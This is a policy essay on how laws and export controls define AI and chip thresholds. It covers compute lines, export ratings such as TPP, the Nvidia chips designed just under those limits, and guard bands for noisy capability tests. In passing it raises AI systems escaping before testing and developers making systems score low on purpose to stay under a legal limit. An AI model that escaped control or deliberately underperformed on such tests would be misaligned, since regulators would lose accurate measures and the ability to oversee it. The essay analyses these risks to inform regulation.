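The European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, entered into force in August 2024. On these assumptions, by December 2026 a developer could match a model from August 2024 trained with 10^25 operations by using about 8 × 10^23, a thirteenth as many.

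The factor of three is a reasonable but rough estimate from past data. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Their range was five to fourteen months. At those rates, matching a 10^25-operation training run three years later could take anywhere from 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a 25-fold spread. As a cruder check, METR reports that by some measures the NanoGPT task has become 700 times more efficient since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. That is about 2.4-fold a year, for a model far smaller than any a legislator would worry about. AI systems now do part of the research on training methods, so the current rate may well be higher than either figure, and legislators cannot write the right correction into a statute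 in advance.

Whether a computing-power threshold should fall or rise over time depends on the legislators' aim. If they fear a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less computation to achieve. If they want to cover only the most advanced systems, it has to rise, because the leading companies keep using more computation. Readers cannot tell from the figure of 10^25 alone which aim the legislators had.

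The other cause of drift is the computation used when a model runs, which a training total leaves out. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. On Kelly and colleagues' strict count, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with this reasoning switched off and 44.7% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at its maximum. Training compute was identical in each pair, so a law that counts only training would treat both settings as the same level of risk. The effect is uneven, since Gemini 4 Neon did about as well at low effort as at the highest setting, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

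Both causes would operate even if nobody tried to get around the rule, but people do try. From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, as a proxy for the owner's wealth, and owners bricked up windows to reduce the tax. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* links the same problem in AI rules to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer facing a threshold of 10^25 training operations could stop just short of it and make up the difference by having the model compute for longer each time it is used. The developer could also train a small model on a large model's answers. The small model would then have much of the large one's ability but a modest computing total, unless the law counted the computing used to train both.

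### How drafters have combined the two

Several drafters noticed the problem and combined a computing-power threshold with another criterion. The table compares the AI Act, two versions of SB 1047 (a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024) and the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026. All four impose duties such as testing and reporting for the models they cover, and none bans a model for crossing the threshold.

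| Rule | Compute line | Capable model trained with less | Weak model trained with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The European Commission can designate it | Covered unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 | Covered if it should match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered |
| SB 1047, final text | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | Not covered | Covered unless training cost $100 million or less |
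| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |

The AI Act comes closest to a capability definition. It targets general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10^25 operations in training only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. The developer, which knows the model best, bears the burden of rebutting that presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, and may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission disagrees, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

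In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the European market, and the number of registered users. This route can catch efficient models, but the benchmark criterion names no benchmark and no passing score. The Commission would have to settle every part of a performance measure when it designated a model, very likely with the developer's lawyers involved. Two of the criteria concern how many people use a model, which has little to do with its capabilities.

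The May 2024 version of SB 1047 dealt better with improvements in training methods. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, it covered any model trained on enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. As methods improve, smaller training runs qualify without an official having to amend the number. A developer can also apply the rule before training, because it depends on what the developer should expect. Its weakness is that it relies on comparison with a model that did not yet exist. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A court in 2027 would have to work out how well a 10^26 model of 2024 would have done on "commonly used" benchmarks, on many of which newer models now score near the maximum.

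The final text of SB 1047 replaced the performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The earlier text covered models that met either the compute threshold or the performance test, while the final text covered only models that met both the compute and cost thresholds. This change would have narrowed the definition in two ways. It removed capable models trained with little computation, and it excluded models trained with a lot of computation for $100 million or less. As chips get cheaper, even a training run well above 10^26 operations could fall below the cost threshold.

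The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model purely by compute, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Heavier duties depend on the developer's finances. Under the July text, a company must hire an independent verifier only if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Capability matters only for suspension. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could not suspend an equally dangerous model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations, because it would fall below the compute line. The regulator could raise that line but not lower it, although the bill also tells it to take better algorithms into account.

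Trahan has since published a revised FRONTIER Act, so the July definition may not be the final one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describe a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which leaves the choice of measure to the regulator. Government evaluators could require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The statute would not fix a proxy, but a developer could not tell from the draft whether officials will limit its chips or its test scores.

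A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk from superintelligence, defines its ban by computing power. Countries would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. If training efficiency triples each year, a run just under the upper limit in late 2027 would produce a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations in late 2025, which is nearly the level at which European regulators presume systemic risk. To prevent such gains, the draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. That would work only if governments could detect a better algorithm, which may fit in a short file, as reliably as they can detect a building full of chips.

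### Which measure should carry the ban

A law that defines the capability itself doesn't need to use compute as a proxy for harm. But a court would have to apply a particular test, and test scores are proxies too. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the benchmark's own tests. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR judged that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge. Training models on NanoGPT would inflate their results on the speedrun, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does so.

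A good test still tracks real ability much more closely than computing power does. A regulator can also make a test more accurate by replacing outdated tasks, but counting operations more carefully will not show what a model can do.

The main argument for measuring computing power is timing, since a capability test has to wait for a trained model. If the danger begins during training, for instance because a system might escape before anyone has tested it, then a limit on computing power is one of the few rules that can take effect in time, and it may be worth accepting even though it is crude. The treaty draft is based on that fear, and it also has to work between governments that would not let each other's inspectors near their best models. The sample clause concerns lost jobs, which come from using a system, not training it, so a test between training and release is early enough.

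The consequences of misclassifying a model matter too. If developers who cross a compute threshold must file a notice and hand over the model for testing, those with harmless models lose time and money but little else. If the penalty is prison, people could be imprisoned for building a harmless model. Compute is therefore a reasonable first filter but a poor basis for a criminal ban. The filter also needs a way to cover models below the threshold, as the AI Act has, because it misses efficient models, which become more numerous every year.

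For the sample clause, that might mean adding:

> Anyone who plans to train an AI system using more than 10^25 operations must notify the regulator beforehand and submit the finished system for testing. The regulator may require a test of any other system if it has reasonable grounds to think the system could complete 80 of the projects.

The figure of 10^25 is a placeholder. To set it properly, the regulator would need to know how much compute was used to train models such as Fable 5.2. Developers rarely publish this, so the law should require them to report it in confidence. Suppose the reports showed that reaching 120 projects takes about 10^27 operations today. A filter at 10^25 would then leave a hundredfold margin. If efficiency triples each year, that margin would run out in a little over four years. At the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, it would last 33 months, or less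 if developers can make up the missing projects by using more computation when they run the model.

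## How export controls have used performance limits on computers and chips

Since 1991, American export officials have used speed to decide which computers a company needs a licence to sell to countries such as China, and since 2022 they have done the same for AI chips. These limits have repeatedly gone out of date. Officials have also replaced the formula for measuring speed several times, usually because buyers or manufacturers had found computing power that it did not count.

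### Millions of operations per second

The original measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took the highest rate at which each processor could do arithmetic and multiplied it by a weight for the length of the numbers, equal to 1/3 plus the number of bits divided by 96. A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds. The exporter then added up the results for all the processors, with a discount for each one after the first. The exporter could calculate the rating from the computer's design, without running a program.

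From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. For about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, it was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. By mid-2000 the civilian limit was 20,000. That August the president raised it to 28,000 and dropped the separate military limit. It was 85,000 by the end of 2001 and rose to 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years, or about 2.4-fold a year. Officials did not always update related rules, and one on processing times still used a figure of 500 MTOPS long after the main limit had passed it.

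The limit kept rising because officials set it by what was on sale. In August 2000 they expected manufacturers to be selling large numbers of eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS within months, and thought nobody could control such a common machine, so they chose 28,000. This was practical, but it did not take into account how dangerous a 28,000-MTOPS computer is. Congress required the president to report, with each change, whether other countries could supply such machines, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August report covered 22 military uses, although a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 on computers rated up to 28,000. Of the 172, 47 ran on computers rated between the old civilian limit and the new one.

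The evidence for the January 2002 increase was even weaker. The president's report said ten named companies would be selling 32-processor servers, rated near 190,000, by early 2002. When GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making one. The forecast came from computer manufacturers, who wanted a higher limit, and officials had not done a formal study of foreign supply. An AI regulator who relies on developers to say which abilities will soon be common would have the same problem.

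Buyers could legally get round the limit by linking computers into clusters, because the rating applied to each computer separately. By 1999 engineers had linked ordinary machines into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set a year later. Linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security", and GAO called the whole control system ineffective.

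Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The State Department thought clusters had made the control futile, but a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. GAO criticised the limit in 2000 because countries could get around it by building clusters, and criticised the higher limit in 2002 because it would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. Both criticisms can be right. A cluster does well on a problem that splits into independent parts and badly on one whose parts must constantly exchange results, and a single rating cannot capture that difference.

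The rating was also a poor guide to individual machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the speed of memory and internal connections, so actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. GAO described several alternatives. One, which resembles a capability ban, was to set the limit using a standard benchmark program such as Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a large set of equations. Critics pointed out that the result changed with the operating system. Some industry representatives added that manufacturers would never agree on a benchmark and that designers could get round it once officials had chosen one.

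### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States adopted a new formula in April 2006, after agreeing on it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinated their export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the American export rules, explained the change in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula was hard to calculate, and it did little to distinguish computers built from cheap, widely available processors from specialised supercomputers, which mattered more for national security.

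Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) is a weighted sum over the processors in a computer:

> APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed each type achieved on real applications. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit was 0.75 WT.

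The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles a second and completes two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a server with four such processors rates 0.00624 WT. The rating of a larger machine depends on how its builder connects the processors. Only the fastest single server counts if the connection is an ordinary network such as Ethernet, but every processor counts if the manufacturer designed the network specially.

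| Machine with 1,024 processors | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | APP (WT) | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 four-processor servers on Ethernet | 5.3 | 0.006 | No |
| Cray XT3, same processor speed, special network | 5.3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Cray X1E, vector processors, special network | 18.5 | 16.6 | Yes |

The ordinary cluster and the Cray XT3 can do the same amount of arithmetic, but the Cray's rating is 256 times higher. Livermore estimated in 2000 that clusters performed up to a third as well as the best parallel computers, so a ratio of 256 is hard to defend as a measure of what a buyer could do. The 2006 formula did not solve this problem, because it kept the old practice of leaving ordinary clusters out of the count. Officials chose a limit of 0.75 WT partly because Chinese engineers were already building clusters of comparable power from parts that anyone could buy.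 That was probably the right decision for an export control, which is useless if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, but the availability of parts would not justify the same leniency in a ban on building a dangerous machine.

The new limit also went out of date. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reproduces a later American rule that raised it after a Wassenaar meeting in December 2009. A worse problem appeared when officials began to worry about AI chips. The 2006 formula ignores all arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, because cheap processors had become good at it and counting it made them look up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were. AI training relies mostly on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula would give an AI chip with no 64-bit arithmetic an APP of zero. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, does 624 trillion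 8-bit operations a second but fewer than 10 trillion 64-bit ones.

### Total Processing Performance and the chips built to fit under it

In late August 2022, the US government sent Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, notices limiting their exports. A general rule followed on 7 October, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes. It brought short numbers back into the count. The measure, now called Total Processing Performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits:

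> TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For the A100 this gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The chip does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which are twice as long, so the result is the same (312 × 16 = 4,992) and a manufacturer gains nothing by choosing one length over the other.

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The reason goes back to the clusters of the 1990s. A developer trains a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links should waste much of the chips' speed. The links of Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with links that ran at 400. For the next generation, it cut the links of the H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. The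 A800 and H800 kept all of their AI arithmetic speed. The H800 needed no licence, even though it had more than three times the TPP limit.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test, which had proved too easy to meet, and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Manufacturers could have avoided that limit by selling several smaller chips in place of one large one, so the rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Half of an A100 would have had a TPP of 2,496, well under the main limit, but it would still have needed a licence because its density would have been the same. A quarter would not have needed one, because its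 TPP would have been only 1,248.

*More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the rule also required exporters to notify the government before shipping some chips below these limits. This applied to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it met neither condition.

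| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 shows how closely a manufacturer can design a chip to fit a limit. Its TPP was 1.3% below the start of the notification band. It has about the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, but only 15% of the TPP. The large area kept down its performance density, which is TPP divided by area. With the same TPP on 740 square millimetres or less, the chip would have had a density of at least 3.2 and fallen into the band. Nvidia also restored the full link speed, since the rule no longer limited it.

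The rule also did not limit memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the H100's 3.35. Memory speed often determines how fast a trained model can generate answers, so the H20 was good for running AI models even though it was weak for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well, and any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed.

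The 2023 rule exempted gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company sold Chinese gamers a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

None of this was illegal, because a manufacturer that builds to a limit is complying with it. The A800 and H800 resulted more from a badly chosen test than from bad faith. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but for a year the rule mostly restricted the speed of the links between chips.

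### The rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, relaxed the control for some chips that were well over the earlier limits. Officials would review applications to export these chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X, which was already on sale, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the new limit. The 28,000 MTOPS limit was likewise just above the expected eight-processor machines.

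The rule's other conditions reflect what officials learned from the H20. A chip qualifies only if it was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer cannot design a new one to fit. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the figures in the application. A company may ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to American customers.

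All of these limits apply to chips that cross a border, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control to rented computing. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and then starts supplying Chinese companies on that scale, its owner or operator also needs a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

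*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 5,100 H20s. If the H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly a quarter of the training total at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The American rule limits how much computing power a customer has at once but not how long the customer can use it, so in a year the same chips would get close to that total.

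The rule counts chips together, which the computer controls of the 1990s failed to do. It adds up the chips in a data centre, or in several "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work as one. Much can depend on what counts as linked, as the 2006 distinction between ordinary and special networks shows. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. On the firm's account of the test, a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would seem to stay under the threshold at every one. It would have trouble training one large model that way, but not running many copies of a model it had already trained.

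The November rule also uses "Super Intelligence" where the bureau used to write "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". American regulations therefore use the term for technology that nobody thinks can outperform people at most mental work. A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would invite the argument that it covers all AI.

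### A control with no number: "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar countries based their controls on hacking tools on function rather than performance. In December 2013 they agreed to control equipment and software for creating, delivering or communicating with "intrusion software", and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, that also either extracts or alters data or changes the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

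The members wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But their definition also covered much of the daily work of people who defend computers. To show a manufacturer that its product has a security flaw, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits the flaw. If the manufacturer was abroad, sending it the program and an explanation could have required an export licence. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the control in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government withdrew the proposal and went back to renegotiate the wording.

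In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording from "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control" of it. The United States' version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and added an exception for many legitimate sales.

The 2013 control set no performance limit, so manufacturers could not design a product to stay just under one, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip. But its definition covered any tool that performed the function, however crude, and the members fixed this by considering why people share the knowledge. The British draft bill on superintelligence also lists hacking skills without saying how good a system must be at them, but it rules out good intentions as a defence. The history of the 2013 control suggests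 that the bill's sponsors will come under pressure to set a performance level or allow that defence.

### What carries over to AI systems

The 2006 guide to APP says an export rating must be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to give one number for each computer. TPP meets all four requirements, since anyone with the H20's data sheet can multiply 148, its speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, by 16 to get 2,368. A score on the Remote Labor Index is also a single number, and an auditor could repeat the test, but the test is expensive and needs human evaluators. The score also depends on software, since the same model passes a different number of projects when the scaffold changes.

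A chip's rating is a theoretical peak, which the guide calls a "not to exceed" value. Real programs run slower, so a limit on peak speed will cover some chips that are less useful than their ratings suggest. An AI system's test score is closer to a minimum, because somebody else may get more out of the system than the testers did. A limit on test scores will therefore miss some systems that are more capable than their scores suggest.

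Nvidia could design the H20 to within 1.3% of an export limit because it could calculate the chip's rating before making one. AI developers cannot match that precision, because they generally learn what a model can do only after training it. A developer that wanted a system to pass exactly 119 of 240 projects would have to train it, test it and then limit its performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) avoided this problem by using training compute to identify the advanced models it covered. It restricted the export of those models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The bureau never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

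As with chips, companies will improve whatever a limit leaves out. The 2022 rule did not limit arithmetic speed if the links were slow, and the 2023 rule did not limit memory. The longer version of the sample clause gives a system 24 hours for each project. A developer could lawfully sell one that passes 130 projects but takes 30 hours over each, and few employers would care about the extra six hours. For each condition in the test, the drafter should ask what a company would build if failing that condition alone made the system lawful. The regulator would lose little by setting the time limit at several weeks, since a system slower than that would be much less of a threat to anyone's job.

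Lawful AI systems can also be combined, much as chips are combined into clusters. If two such systems each pass 70 projects, with 15 in common, a simple program that sends each project to the right system would pass 125.

The January 2026 rule offers a more hopeful lesson. By covering only chips already on sale, it made designing to the limit pointless. A ban on AI could use a date in a similar way, to protect people who already rely on a system that was lawful when they bought it:

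> This ban does not apply to a system that was on public sale on 1 January 2027, in the form in which the developer sold it on that date.

Under the exemption, the company's existing customers would not suddenly be committing a crime if somebody later found a scaffold that took Fable 5.2 from 99 projects to 121. The words "in the form" matter because developers often update a model without changing its name, and an updated model would need a new test. The exemption suits a clause about jobs, where the harm builds up slowly enough for Parliament or Congress to respond. In a ban on systems that can help build a biological weapon, it would protect the systems that legislators most wanted to stop.

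## Setting the threshold when capability rises in small steps

Apart from the older systems that this exemption protects, the sample clause sorts every AI system by whether it passes at least 120 projects. That limit is arbitrary. A system that passes 119 would put about as many people out of work, and a legislator could defend a limit of 100 or 140 just as well. Speed limits are also arbitrary, but a driver can check a speedometer, while an AI developer has only a noisy test.

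### Stopping just short

Suppose a developer updates its system every month and each update adds two projects. The system goes from 99 of the 240 projects to 119 in ten months, and the eleventh update takes it over the limit. Somebody who judges each update separately will find none of the eleven dangerous, because two more projects never turn a harmless system into a harmful one. Actual releases have been less gradual. Anthropic's Fable, for example, went from about 43 projects to about 99 in one release. But a developer produces many versions during training and chooses which to sell, so it and all its competitors can stop at 119. The public would then have perhaps ten systems that each do 49.6% of the work, under a law meant to keep AI from doing half of it.

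Nvidia's chips for China show one manufacturer designing to a limit. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) measured similar behaviour across Japan's car market, where fuel-economy targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the targets for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kg had to travel 16 km on a litre, but a car one kilogram heavier had to travel only 13. A carmaker with a model just below a step could comply by adding a little weight, without changing the engine.

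Economists can measure this by estimating how many cars there would be at each weight if the rule had no steps, and counting the excess at each step. In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee found that 10% of vehicles were bunched at the steps. Heavier cars impose costs on other people, for instance by doing more damage in crashes. They estimated this cost at $1,500 for each car whose weight the rule had changed, or about $700 million a year, though the estimate differs between drafts. So the rule made some cars worse on a quality it wasn't meant to control.

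An AI developer whose system scored 125 would have similar options. It could remove the system's ability to animate, which would lower the score to 119, and sell a system just as good at everything else. A regulator could look for the same pile-up that Ito and Sallee found. If fifteen systems scored between 110 and 119 and none scored between 120 and 129, developers would clearly be managing their scores. But the regulator could not tell from the scores whether developers had stopped improving their systems or had made them do badly on the test.

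One remedy is to make requirements change gradually instead of in steps. *What is the Optimum Policy Design for Fuel Economy Compliance?* (Ito) describes the fuel-economy targets that the United States adopted in 2012, which decline as a car's footprint increases. Carmakers still have a reason to make cars slightly bigger, but no particular size is worth aiming for. A ban needs a cutoff, because a system is either lawful or not. But the duties on systems below the cutoff can increase gradually with their scores, so that a developer gains less by stopping at any one score.

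### Measurement error and guard bands

A developer that stops at 119 also relies on the test being exact, and it isn't. Suppose the 240 projects are a random sample of the remote work that legislators care about, and a system could do exactly half of all such work. It will not score exactly 120 every time, because some samples happen to contain more of the jobs it can do. The usual size of the deviation, called the standard error, is:

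> √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 240) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points

That is nearly eight projects. If the regulator just compared the score with 120, a system exactly at the limit would score below it 47% of the time.

A guard band deals with this by requiring action at a lower score. About 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value. The regulator subtracts 1.645 × 3.2, or 5.3 points, from 50% and acts from about 44.7%, which is 107 projects. A system that can do half the work would then score too low to trigger action only about one time in twenty. Fable 5.2, at about 99 projects, would be eight below the threshold instead of 21.

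The cost falls on systems that are lawful. One that can do 45% of the work would trigger action more than half the time. A larger test reduces both kinds of mistake:

| Projects in the test | Standard error (points) | Score at which action starts | Chance that a lawful system at 45% triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 | 39.4% | 81% |
| 240 | 3.2 | 44.7% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 47.4% | 6% |
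| 10,000 | 0.5 | 49.2% | Almost none |

The human work for 10,000 projects would cost about $2 million at the index's median price of $200, and probably more because a few projects are very expensive. A government could afford that, but finding 10,000 varied projects and keeping them secret would be much harder.

A developer's lawyer could object to the whole calculation because the tightened clause refers to 240 particular projects, which makes it legally irrelevant whether they represent other work. On that reading, only luck in each run matters. In the earlier example, the system's result is a coin toss on 128 of the projects and fixed on the rest. Its score varies by about 5.7 projects from run to run, so the guard band would start at 111. Averaging four complete runs would raise that starting point to about 115. Repeating the test reduces this kind of error but does not correct for an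 unrepresentative set. Legislators should say which reading they intend. The guard band that treats the projects as a sample is the better fit for a clause about lost jobs, because those jobs depend on work outside the official set.

The figure of 5% also applies to one test of one system. If twenty systems are exactly at the limit, at least one will probably escape the ban. A developer that submits ten slightly different versions of such a system has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, so the regulator should pool the results of repeated tests instead of accepting the most favourable one.

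### How wide the intervals are for real models

The simple formula applies to a test in which each project counts equally. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, is harder to estimate because it depends on a fitted curve and a small number of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, to 31. This lowered the top of the range of plausible values for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people take on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest.

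The range widened again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test. Testers therefore had very little evidence about where it would start to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

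Suppose a law banned systems with a time horizon above 40 hours. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times the estimate, and with errors in that proportion a cautious regulator would have to act at an estimated horizon of about seven hours. Opus 4.6 would be well past that point, although the best estimate of its horizon is less than a third of the legal limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a recent doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that pace, the guard band from seven to 40 hours would cover almost nine months of progress.

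A defendant could also dispute every choice in the analysis. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes, although the model passed about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which pulled the fitted curve down. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages the times of people who succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend survives, so this matters less for research than it seems, but it could decide a case under a law with a fixed limit.

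### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. They argued about this limit for much of the 1980s. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached instruments outside the country. These estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of two, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could look like anything from 75 to 300, and about half of all tests at the limit would have looked like violations.

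The estimates also had a bias that averaging over more tests could not remove. The Americans had learned how signal strength relates to explosive force from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lies on older and colder rock that absorbs less, so the same bomb produced a stronger signal there. Using the Nevada scale would have overestimated its force by a factor of two or three. Officials corrected for this but disagreed about the size of the correction.

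In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, but many seismologists thought the Soviet Union was complying. The CIA changed its method in 1986, which lowered its estimates, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of tests was consistent with a country observing the limit. The whole series, with estimates scattered around a ceiling, was fairly good evidence of compliance, though one test slightly above the limit would have proved very little.

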